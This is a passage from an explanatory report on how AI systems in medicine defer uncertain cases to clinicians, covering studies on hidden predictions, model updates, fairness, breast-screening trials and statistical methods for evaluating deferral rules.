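This may mean that practice or training would solve the problem. But the experienced clinicians were also older, more often male and more often physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test the difference for significance. Professional role probably doesn't explain the difference, because missed treatments rose by about as much among physicians (11 points) as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (10 points).

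### What a real deferral rule would hide

Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so that they could separate clinicians' reactions from the quality of the deferral rule. Hospitals do not have the true diagnoses when they treat patients, so a real rule would hide more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

The model made 135 predictions, three for each patient. The system hid 28 of them, including about three that were correct. The paper's appendix gives the accuracy of the other 107 as 91%, so about ten wrong predictions probably remained visible, although the main text says the system hid every wrong one.

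For those 107 conditions, the predictions helped. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 76% of the time without AI, 81% when they saw every prediction, and 83% in the group with deferral. Combining these rates with the ones in the table gives a rough estimate for all 135 decisions:

| Policy | Correct treatment decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 99 (73%) |
| Show every prediction | 101 (75%) |
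| Hide the 28 predictions chosen in the study | 104 (77%) |
| Hide only half of those 28, plus 20 of the others | 102 (76%) |

The last row shows a made-up but more realistic rule, which loses over half of the advantage that hiding predictions has over showing them all. The row also assumes that clinicians would decide the 20 extra hidden conditions as well as they do without AI. If they miss more treatments for those conditions too, the rest of the advantage could disappear.

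The clinicians in this study made every decision themselves, even when they saw a prediction. If the model instead decided the 107 conditions it didn't defer, with 91% accuracy, the total correct would rise to about 113 (84%). Because clinicians often overrode correct predictions, letting the model decide these cases would improve accuracy more than hiding its mistakes. But that 91% depends on having used the true diagnoses to remove the worst predictions.

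### How the deferral message changes accuracy

In an earlier experiment, telling people that a model had deferred a case made them more accurate. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online participants to look for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each person judged 80 photographs that a model had deferred. The researchers varied whether the screen mentioned the deferral and whether it showed the model's prediction.

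Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when they were told only that the model had deferred. Showing them the model's prediction lowered accuracy from an average of 60.2% to 57.8%. Bondi and colleagues think participants may have concentrated harder when they knew a photograph was difficult.

Predictions hurt because people had more to lose from the wrong ones than to gain from the right ones. When the model was right, most participants already agreed with it, so showing the prediction without mentioning the deferral raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. When the model was wrong, showing the prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. If w is the share of deferred cases that the model gets wrong, then showing the prediction helps only if

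5.1 × (1 − w) > 8.7 × w,

which means that w must be below 37%. In the experiment it was 50%. In a hospital the two effects would have different sizes, but the same calculation would show whether to hide predictions on deferred cases. Hiding them isn't always best, since the radiologists studied by Sun and colleagues did best when they saw the AI's output on selected X-rays.

Participants also did worse on the photographs that the model got wrong. Without seeing a prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model got right, but on only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. The volunteers who had originally labelled the Serengeti photographs were individually right about 96% of the time. They were different people working on mostly easier photographs, but the contrast shows that an expert's average accuracy may be a poor guide to their accuracy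 on deferred cases.

Two differences between the studies may explain why mentioning the deferral helped with the Serengeti photographs but led clinicians to miss treatments. Participants in the photograph study answered a single question about each photograph, while the clinicians saw scores for some medical conditions next to a blank for another. The photograph study also had no experimental condition without AI, because all the participants knew that a model was involved. Bondi and colleagues don't expect their result to hold for other tasks, so a hospital would have to test its own message on its own clinicians.

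### Update opacity

A doctor might enter the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after it, and get two different diagnoses. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls it update opacity when experts who inspect a model can't tell why its current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same data. Most methods for explaining a model deal only with its current version, so they can't show what has changed.

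The doctor then has to decide which version to believe, and may choose the new one simply because it is newer. Habits formed with version 1 can also carry over to version 2, as in Bansal and colleagues' example of the doctor and the elderly patients. Hatherley argues that clinicians eventually adjust, but take longer and make more mistakes in the meantime if they can't see what has changed.

The same thing could happen with deferred cases, even though the clinician sees no prediction. Suppose 20% of the patients version 1 deferred had pneumonia, and clinicians have come to expect this rate. Version 2 defers a different group, half of whom have pneumonia. A clinician examines a deferred patient and finds a sign twice as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. The probability of pneumonia is now 67%, but a clinician who still expects the old rate would estimate 33% and might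 not prescribe antibiotics.

One objection is that this is a double standard, because experts' opinions and clinical guidelines also change without explanation. Hatherley accepts that unexplained changes cause trouble anywhere, and cites doctors' confusion when advice on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about a change of mind, and that a little new information rarely changes a person's judgement as unpredictably as it can change a model's output. The most convincing part of the reply is that one update can affect far more patients than one doctor's change of mind.

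Another objection is that clinicians don't need to understand a model that has proved reliable. Hatherley replies that it's often unclear whether the model or the clinician is more reliable, and that the answer can differ between the whole population and a particular group of patients.

Hatherley considers several remedies, all with drawbacks:

- Explanations that compare versions would tell a clinician why version 1 gave one diagnosis and version 2 another. They would only approximate what the models do, and could make a wrong answer more convincing.
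- Update cards would list changes in accuracy, training data and known weaknesses. They are impractical if a model changes every few days, and they reveal little about an individual patient.
- Training for compatibility can limit improvement, and it requires agreed diagnoses, which don't exist for conditions such as sepsis.
- Interpretable models are simple enough for users to follow, so they could remove the opacity altogether. They may be less accurate, although researchers disagree about how often this is true.

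Hatherley concludes that interpretable models may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions until better remedies exist. A simpler step for hospitals that use deferral would be to tell clinicians after each update how the mix of deferred patients has changed. In the pneumonia example, this would correct the mistake without anyone having to understand the model.

### Whether deferral removes bias or moves it

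Suppose a model misses 10% of ill men and 25% of ill women, while clinicians miss 15% of ill men and 25% of ill women. If the system defers all women to clinicians, the team still misses 10% of ill men and 25% of ill women. The bias has moved from the model to the clinicians. It is also harder to find, because the model no longer decides about women, so an audit of its decisions would show no gap.

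Some systems abstain at different rates for different groups of patients, as the diabetes study found for patients from lower-income families. Whether this helps those patients depends on how clinicians treat them, so an audit has to cover the final decisions of the system and the clinicians together.

Deferral can also cause new human errors by changing the mix of cases that people see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three standard deferral rules on chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. When the rules deferred 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the pneumothorax cases, probably because the model had seen so few examples.

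They then asked 226 members of the public to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. One of the deferral rules had selected the images. Some participants saw equal numbers of each type, while others saw sets in which 90% of the images were of one type. Nobody received feedback on their answers.

Participants did worse on whichever type of galaxy was more common. They recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies in the balanced set, but only 62% when nine out of ten galaxies were smooth. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expect a mixture of answers, as students do in a multiple-choice exam, and doubt themselves after giving the same answer repeatedly. In the unbalanced sets, participants who switched answers after a long run of identical ones were more often wrong.

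Suppose that 32 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax and the system defers 100 patients. About 12 to 15 of those 100 would have a pneumothorax, which is close to the 90–10 split in the experiment, so radiologists might raise more false alarms. But earlier research on visual search, including breast screening, found that people make the opposite error and overlook rare targets. A study of galaxies can't show which error radiologists would make with deferred X-rays.

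### Suppressing predictions in emergency departments

In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) studied accuracy and fairness when a system hides doubtful predictions from clinicians. They used records from emergency departments in Nashville and Boston. One model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care, and another predicted at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. A separate auditor model flagged predictions likely to be wrong or uncertain, and the system hid them.

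Brown and colleagues simulated how clinicians would respond to each prediction, with no clinicians taking part. They took clinicians' own judgements from the recorded triage scores and discharge decisions. The simulated clinicians changed their minds only if the model predicted a worse outcome than they had. When it did, they always changed their minds for patients who were elderly, took several medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and 20% of the time for everyone else.

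The table gives the AUROC for each task, using the best of three auditing methods in the last column.

| Task | Model alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians shown every prediction | Clinicians with doubtful predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nashville triage | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Boston triage | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Nashville discharge | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
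| Boston discharge | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

At triage, where the model was better than the clinicians, hiding predictions lost at least half of the benefit of showing them. At discharge, where the clinicians were better, hiding predictions prevented most or all of the harm from showing them. The combination beat both the model and the clinicians only for discharge in Nashville. The paper concludes that hiding predictions improves performance when clinicians outperform the model, but in Boston the clinicians did better at discharge without any predictions.

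Brown and colleagues measured fairness by averaging the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates between racial, age and sex groups. In three of the four tasks, the more accurate of the two, model or clinicians, was also significantly fairer. Hiding predictions was at least as fair as the clinicians' own decisions when the model was more accurate. When the clinicians were more accurate, they were either fairer than at least one of the auditing methods or did not differ significantly in fairness. This suggests a hospital can't assume that handing a case to a clinician makes the decision fairer.

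The simulation assumes that clinicians who see no prediction decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour and colleagues found that this was not fully true. The records may also make clinicians' decisions look worse than they were in cases where prompt treatment prevented the predicted outcome.

Brown and colleagues also warn that clinicians may come to assume that any prediction they see has passed a check. If drift then makes the model worse and nobody updates the auditor, more wrong predictions will reach clinicians who have become less likely to question them. An update to the model could have the same effect.

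### When the model is better than the physician

In October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft AI presents in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system and a group of physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without them. On emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%, according to 박's iNews24 article *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026).

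These differences are large, and other comparisons show the same pattern. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists reports of language models outperforming physicians at gathering information, choosing tests and recommending treatments. For tasks like these, we can no longer assume that clinicians are more accurate than the model.

But average accuracy doesn't show whether deferral would help. If the system gets 83 of 100 difficult cases right, a perfect deferral rule would get between 83 and 100 right, depending on how many of the 17 cases the system gets wrong could be diagnosed by physicians.

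A real deferral rule can't pick out exactly those 17 cases. Suppose it defers the 20 cases about which the system is least certain, and the system would have been right on ten of them. If physicians were right on 36% of these cases too, they would get about seven right, and deferral would lower the total correct from 83 to 80. Deferral would help only if they got more than ten right. The study can't show whether they would, because it compared overall scores and didn't test deferring the system's uncertain cases to physicians.

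The comparison may also overstate the difference that would be found in a hospital. The physicians were generalists, and the iNews24 article quotes the criticism that specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard. Journals also publish such cases because they are unusual, so results on them are weak evidence of how well a system would recognise patients with nothing seriously wrong. Microsoft has begun a study of real patients with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should be more informative.

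The review *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. People sometimes relied on the AI too much and sometimes too little. The review covers many ways of combining people and AI, so its average doesn't rule out gains from a good deferral rule.

### Clinicians' time

A clinician who would do better than the model still needs enough time to do so. Bondi and colleagues accounted for this by capping the share of cases their rule could defer, then choosing the range of model scores that gave the highest accuracy within that cap. They set the cap at 1%, or about 1,000 photographs a month out of 109,000. They estimated that people would need at most about three hours to check these, compared with 302 hours for the whole set.

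The saving is probably smaller than that. The figure of 302 hours assumes ten seconds for every photograph, but the paper's estimate for easy ones is one second. At that speed, the whole set would take about 33 hours, so the deferred 1% of photographs would account for about 8% of the work. Hospitals that estimate workload from the number of deferred cases could make the same mistake, because those cases are likely to take longer than average.

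An update can make clinicians less accurate by suddenly increasing the number of cases deferred to them. Suppose a clinic has 40 hours of clinicians' time a week, enough for 240 deferred cases at ten minutes each. After an update, the system defers 480, which leaves five minutes per case. The clinicians' accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, below the 80% the model would have achieved on these cases.

| Policy for the 480 cases | Correct decisions |
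|---|---|
| Clinicians decide all of them, in five minutes each | 360 |
| The model decides all of them | 384 |
| Clinicians decide 240, in ten minutes each, and the model decides the rest | 396 |

With these invented numbers, sending every doubtful case to a clinician is the worst of the three policies, even though clinicians with enough time are better than the model. Fatigue could have a similar effect to haste, as with the radiologists whose specificity fell during the morning.

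When time is short, the clinic should compare how much accuracy a clinician adds per minute on each case. If a clinician spends 20 minutes on a case and raises the chance of a correct decision by 20 percentage points, the gain is one point per minute. If another case takes two minutes and the chance rises by five points, the gain is 2.5 points per minute. Ten of these short cases would take the same 20 minutes and add half a correct decision on average, compared with a fifth for the long case. The clinic should give more weight to preventing more dangerous mistakes, so a long case could still come first when an error might be fatal.

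## How deferral rules are evaluated

A hospital that adopts a deferral rule needs to know whether the rule improves decisions about its patients, but the usual measures can conflict. In a hypothetical example, a model and a group of clinicians each assess the same 1,000 patients, who are divided into five groups of 200 by the model's confidence. From the highest-confidence group to the lowest, the model assesses 196, 190, 180, 160 and 124 patients correctly, and the clinicians assess 188, 184, 178, 170 and 140 correctly. The rule defers patients to the clinicians, starting with the group in which the model is least confident.

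| Coverage | Accuracy on kept cases | Clinicians' accuracy on deferred cases | Team accuracy | Cost-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.0% | – | 85.0% | 150 |
| 80% | 90.8% | 70.0% | 86.6% | 146 |
| 60% | 94.3% | 77.5% | 87.6% | 148 |
| 40% | 96.5% | 81.3% | 87.4% | 162 |
| 20% | 98.0% | 84.0% | 86.8% | 180 |
| 0% | – | 86.0% | 86.0% | 200 |

Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides itself. Accuracy on these cases rises with each row down the table, so a developer can advertise 98% by deferring four patients in five. Team accuracy counts both the model's and the clinicians' decisions. It peaks at 60% coverage and falls as coverage drops further, because the rule starts to defer cases that the model gets right more often than the clinicians do.

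The last column also charges for clinicians' time. In general,

loss = c₁ × missed cases + c₂ × false alarms + d × deferrals,

where c₁, c₂ and d are the penalties for each. The table sets c₁ and c₂ to 1 and d to 0.06, and the best coverage is then 80%. Raising c₁ to penalise missed cases more heavily, as in the earlier sepsis example, could change the best coverage again.

Researchers often plot the error rate on the cases a model keeps against coverage, the share of cases it keeps. Here, error rises from 2.0% at 20% coverage to 15.0% at full coverage. A lower curve means the model's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. But the curve would look the same if the clinicians got every deferred case wrong, so it can't show whether deferral helps.

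Random deferral is a useful benchmark. If the hospital deferred 40% of patients at random, team accuracy would be 85.4%, compared with 85.0% for the model alone. The rule reaches 87.6% while deferring the same share, so most of its advantage over the model alone comes from choosing which patients to defer.

### Which errors and which patients

Even team accuracy can hide many missed cases when disease is rare. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* applied a commercial AI system to past scans from Norway's breast-screening programme. If the AI had cleared the 70% of scans with the lowest scores, about 99.9% of the cleared women would have had no cancer on record, but 732 would have had cancer.

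Of these 732 women, 107 had cancers that radiologists had found at screening (1.8% of all screen-detected cancers). Screening would have missed these cancers if nobody had read the scans. For 12 of the 107, both radiologists had given a suspicion score of at least 3 out of 5. The other 625 women had interval cancers (34.5% of all such cancers), which the radiologists had also missed, so sending those scans to radiologists would not necessarily have helped.

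A hospital therefore needs separate counts of missed cases and false alarms, both overall and for each group of patients. It also helps to know whether clinicians would have found the missed cases.

### The effect of deferring a case

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat deferral like a medical treatment and measure its effect on accuracy. Each case i has two potential outcomes. T_i(1) is 1 if the clinician would decide it correctly and 0 otherwise, and T_i(0) is the same for the model. The effect of deferring the case is

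τ_i = T_i(1) − T_i(0).

The benefit of deferring a case to the clinician is +1 if only the clinician is right, −1 if only the model is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong.

The effect of deferral is easier to study than the effect of a drug, because nobody can observe how the same patient would do both with and without the drug. When a case is deferred, software can still calculate the model's answer without showing it to anyone. If the hospital stores that answer and later learns the true diagnosis, it can calculate the effect of deferring in each case.

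The average of τ_i over the deferred cases is the average effect of deferral. At 60% coverage in the table, clinicians are right about 310 of the 400 deferred patients and the model would have been right about 284. The average effect is 26/400, or 6.5 percentage points. Palomba and colleagues prove that

team accuracy − model accuracy = share deferred × average effect,

which here gives 0.4 × 6.5 = 2.6 points. At 80% coverage the average effect is larger, at 8.0 points, but the team gains only 1.6 because the rule defers half as many patients. Reporting either figure alone would be misleading.

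### When the model's answers are missing

If a vendor refuses to release the model's answers for deferred cases, the hospital has only the clinician's decision for each deferred case and only the model's for each kept one. Comparing the two accuracies directly doesn't show whether deferring helps. At 60% coverage, the model is right on 94.3% of its cases and the clinicians on 77.5% of theirs, but deferring to the clinicians still improves the result because their cases are harder.

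Palomba and colleagues instead use regression discontinuity, a method that dates from a 1960 study of scholarships. It compares only cases close to the threshold, where kept and deferred cases should be about equally hard. Let K be the score that the rule uses to rank cases, with higher values favouring the clinician, and let κ be the threshold. They fit one regression to the cases below κ and another to the cases above it, giving the nearest cases the most weight. The effect at the threshold is the gap between the two lines:

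lim(k↓κ) E[T | K = k] − lim(k↑κ) E[T | K = k],

where T is 1 if the system's final decision is right. If the model is right about 82% of cases just below the threshold and clinicians about 88% of those just above it, deferring adds six points for patients at the threshold.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The accuracy that the model and the clinicians would each have must change smoothly across the threshold. This would fail if, for instance, the laboratory ran an extra test on every patient above the same score. Data can contradict the assumption but never confirm it.
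- Deferring one patient must not affect the decision about another. A long queue of deferred cases would break this assumption, which the case-by-case method needs too.
- The hospital must know each case's score, or at least the order in which the rule ranks the cases.

The framework also treats the clinicians as a single expert.

### Seven systems on five datasets

Palomba and colleagues applied both methods to seven deferral systems, including those of Mozannar and Sontag and of Verma and Nalisnick. They used synthetic data and four real datasets (small photographs, galaxies, online hate speech and chest X-rays), and focused on the most accurate system on each dataset.

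The average effect of deferral on accuracy was positive on four of the five datasets and generally grew as the systems deferred fewer cases. For the photographs, it rose from 1.9 percentage points when people decided every case to 26.5 when they decided only the 10% that the system ranked highest for deferral. For chest X-rays, it peaked at 20.9 points at 80% coverage, meaning the system decided 80% of cases. The exception was the galaxy dataset, where deferral reduced accuracy at coverages below 70%, and the gains of 6.8 and 9.6 points at 80% and 90% were not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

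On the X-rays, the effect reached 26.2 points for men. For women it was smaller and not statistically significant, so Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral benefits men but not women. That conclusion is too strong, because a small effect can be real without reaching significance, and establishing a difference requires testing the two effects against each other. The smaller effect is still a good reason to check women's results before installing such a system.

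Effects at the threshold were harder to detect. In the synthetic data, the effect was −35.6 points at 20% coverage, near zero at 40% to 50%, and +48.5 points at 60%. Team accuracy was highest where the effect was near zero, as expected, because a positive effect means the system should defer more cases and a negative effect means it should defer fewer. A hospital with a well-chosen threshold could easily mistake an effect of zero for proof that deferral is useless. On the real datasets, most threshold effects were not significant, partly because the test sets were small.

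The threshold effect also reveals little about cases far from the threshold. Suppose the clinicians in the table of 1,000 patients were right about only 100 people, instead of 140, in the group where the model was least confident. At 60% coverage, the threshold lies between the third and fourth groups, so the effect there would be the same. But the clinicians would be right about 270 of the 400 deferred patients, compared with 284 for the model, so deferral would lower accuracy. Nor does the effect reveal much about errors that an updated model makes with high confidence, which are on the other side of the threshold. Hospitals should therefore require any system they buy to store the model's answer for every deferred case.

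### Past records and live screening

Researchers tested CoDoC and most other deferral systems on past records. Most studies of AI in breast screening have also used historical data, which limits what they can show about how AI would change practice, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. One reason is that no doctor investigated the scans that only the AI would have flagged, so nobody knows whether those women had cancer. Clinicians may also behave differently once the system is in use.

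Breast screening now has large prospective studies as well. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The AI tagged 57% of scans as normal, marked about 1.5% as highly suspicious and made no prediction about the rest. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious scan to be normal, the software displayed an alert and suggested where to look again. These second looks led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

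Two radiologists still read every scan, and in the AI group at least one of them used the AI software. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group for further tests.

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the scans tagged as normal and then switched to their usual software for the others, which left more cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their planned analysis with one that gave most weight to scans that radiologists were about equally likely to read with or without the AI. The result held up in many checks, including one with a placebo in place of the AI, but it still depends on the adjustment being right.

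In PRAIM, a prospective study, the AI never decided a case alone. Eisemann and colleagues simulated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. They estimated that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, with 15.0% fewer recalls. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in scans tagged as normal, which would have been missed if nobody had read them.

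The AI tagged 59% of scans in the AI group as normal, but skipping these would save only about 46% of reading time, because radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each of them and 67 seconds on each of the others.

The developer updated the AI models three times during PRAIM. The main results combine all the versions, so they can't show whether any one update helped or did harm.

### When nobody reads the low-risk scans

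A trial in Córdoba, Spain, came closer to true deferral. Under its AI strategy, the system cleared low-risk scans by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, the plan was for radiologists to read only scans with a risk score above 7.

Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports results for 31,301 women. The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls also rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is about 31 more cancers found and 220 more recalls, or seven extra recalls per extra cancer. The increases came from ordinary mammograms, while both rates stayed stable for tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography.

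An earlier simulation at the same hospital had predicted better results. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists* describes how researchers applied a similar strategy to nearly 16,000 past scans. They found that radiologists could skip more than 70% of the scans without losing sensitivity, and expected recalls to fall by 16.7%. The two strategies were not identical, but a likely reason the results differed is that the simulation had to reuse radiologists' old decisions, whereas radiologists in the trial could see the AI's output and respond to it.

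The trial had a paired design, in which the researchers applied both strategies to the same women instead of randomising them (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). This makes the comparison of detection rates fair. But the women also had standard double reading, so the trial can't show how women fare when the AI alone decides. The researchers call for automatic image-quality checks and continuous monitoring before anyone uses such a system without radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

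The best randomised evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in which AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk mammograms to two (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*). The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (HealthDay, *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*, 2026).

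| Study | Design | Could a scan go without a radiologist? | Cancers found per 1,000, AI and standard | Reading workload with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, 461,818 women | Radiologists chose when to use AI | No | 6.7 and 5.7 | 57% fewer scans, in a simulation |
| Córdoba, 31,301 women | Both strategies for the same women | Only under the AI strategy | 7.3 and 6.3 | 63.6% lower |
| MASAI, 105,934 women | Randomised | No | 6.4 and 5.0 | 44.2% lower |

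*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the source of the MASAI detection and workload figures, pools MASAI with two other prospective studies but advises against using the combined estimate because the studies addressed different questions. None of the three studies in the table both randomised women and let the AI clear scans alone, so it is still uncertain whether that step is safe. More evidence is coming from a three-year trial that England launched in November 2026, which is due to involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

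### What counts as a correct deferral

Researchers can count cancers in a screening study, but it is much harder to judge whether the system was right to defer a particular patient. Yang and Wu (2026) faced this problem when they tested three language models in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*. They used each of 50 synthetic patients four times, revealing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the patient's information, which gave 200 situations. In each one, the model could name a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information or defer to a clinician, without being told how much information was still hidden.

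The models, versions of Qwen, Gemini and GPT, did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. They disagreed even in 37 of the 50 situations where they had all the information. In half of those 50, Qwen requested more information, although none was left. The dataset gives the right diagnosis for each patient but not the right action, so Yang and Wu could not determine which model deferred correctly.

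They also compared Qwen's performance with a simpler choice between diagnosing and abstaining. The totals below follow from their published rates.

| Qwen's options | Correct diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | No diagnosis | Accuracy when it diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose or abstain | 105 | 32 | 63 | 77% |
| Diagnose, ask or defer | 78 | 30 | 92 | 72% |

With three options, Qwen diagnosed fewer patients and was less accurate on those it did diagnose. Withholding more predictions raises accuracy on the remaining cases only if the model withholds the ones it would have got wrong.

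Yang and Wu classify 14 of the original 32 errors as "rescued". Judging from the totals, only one of these became a correct diagnosis and the other 13 became deferrals. No clinician took part, so nobody knows how many of the 13 patients a clinician would have diagnosed correctly. Yang and Wu don't count a deferral as a correct action.

Asking for information had a similarly unclear benefit. Qwen made a diagnosis in 68% of situations after receiving an answer to its own question and in 57% after receiving a randomly chosen item, a difference that could be due to chance. Its diagnoses were about equally accurate in the two conditions, at 65% and 67% respectively.

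Calling a deferral correct only if the model would have been wrong can make useful deferrals look like mistakes. In the table of 1,000 patients at 60% coverage, the model would have been right about 284 of the 400 deferred patients, so 71% of the deferrals would count as mistakes, even though together they produced 26 more correct decisions. A better definition would also require the clinician to be right, but it would still depend on one clinician's answer on one day.

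The value of deferring depends on whether clinicians are more likely than the model to be right about the kind of patient being deferred. We can't observe this for a single patient, but a hospital can estimate it by having several clinicians assess the same case or by grouping similar cases. It can therefore evaluate a deferral rule much more reliably than any individual deferral.

### Comparing four policies before an update

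For an update, the most informative test compares four policies on the same patients:

| Policy | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|
| Clinicians decide every case | To learn what would happen if it suspended the model |
| Version 1 with its current rule | To know how good decisions are now |
| Version 2 with version 1's rule | To learn what the update does if nobody changes the threshold |
| Version 2 with a refitted rule | To learn what the update can achieve |

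The third policy matters because a better model can make the team perform worse if the old threshold is kept, as in the earlier example of 1,000 cases. If the fourth policy beats the second but the third doesn't, the hospital should adopt the update only with the new rule. If clinicians alone do best, it should question whether to use either version.

The hospital can first run version 2 silently while the software records both versions' answers, what each rule would have done, the clinicians' decisions and the outcomes. It should then refit the rule on the first few months of data and test it on later patients.

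As with refitting, clinicians will have to assess a random sample of the patients whom version 1 decided alone, without seeing either model's answer. If the hospital samples one in ten, each sampled patient counts as ten in the analysis. Suppose version 2 would defer 200 patients whom version 1 kept. The sample would include about 20 of them, and if clinicians were right about 16, the estimate would be that they are right about 160 of the 200. With only 20 assessments, the clinicians' true accuracy could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower than estimated, so the hospital should sample more heavily among patients whom version 2 would defer.

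Testing every policy on the same patients makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the second and fourth policies lead to different results for 400 of 5,000 patients, with version 2's team correct on 230 of them and version 1's team correct on the other 170. The gain is 60 patients, or 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.0. If accuracy is around 90%, a comparison of separate groups would need more than twice as many patients in each group to be equally precise.

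A silent run can't show how clinicians will react when the new system defers a case to them, and it doesn't remove the bias caused by treatments that version 1 prompts. After a successful silent run, the hospital should therefore introduce version 2 in stages, ideally choosing at random which wards or patients get it first.

### How long a rare harm can stay hidden

Suppose a hospital assesses 20,000 patients a year and 5% of them, or 1,000, have the disease. One group makes up 2% of patients, so about 20 people in it are ill each year. Under version 1, the system and clinicians together miss 10% of ill patients. Version 2 raises the miss rate to 20% in the small group and changes nothing for anyone else.

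A standard formula gives the number of ill patients the hospital needs under each version to detect the change:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With miss rates of 0.10 and 0.20,

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196.

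At 20 ill patients a year, that takes nearly ten years after the update, even if the hospital already has enough records from version 1.

| Method | Ill patients needed in the group | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Compare patients before and after the update | 196 under each version | 9.8 |
| The same, corrected for checking 20 groups | 374 under each version | 18.7 |
| Silent run on the same patients | 108 | 5.4 |
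| Ten similar hospitals combine their data | 196 under each version | 1.0 |

The silent run assumes that version 2 would newly miss 12% of the group's ill patients and newly catch 2%. All the figures assume that outcomes arrive immediately, so for cancer the hospital would have to add the months or years until diagnosis.

Overall figures would not help, because the hospital's total miss rate would rise only from 10.0% to 10.2%. At 1,000 ill patients a year, detecting a change that small would take about 356 years.

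By the time the hospital had followed 196 ill patients under version 2, the update would have caused about 20 extra missed cases. This number would be the same for a group of any size, since a rarer group only spreads the harm over more years. A silent run avoids this harm because nobody acts on version 2's answers until the hospital has checked them, but few hospitals could wait five years for an update.

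Large studies can also give imprecise estimates for subgroups. Eisemann and colleagues aimed for 200,000 women in each group to judge detection overall. Among the 79,129 women attending their first screening, the estimated change in detection ranged from a 4.6% fall to a 48.5% rise.

Frequent updates make the problem worse. If the developer releases a new version every year, the hospital will see only about 20 ill patients from the small group under each version. It would expect two missed cases at the old rate and four at the new one. Even if the miss rate had doubled, the hospital would have about a 21% chance of seeing two or fewer missed cases and concluding that nothing had changed.
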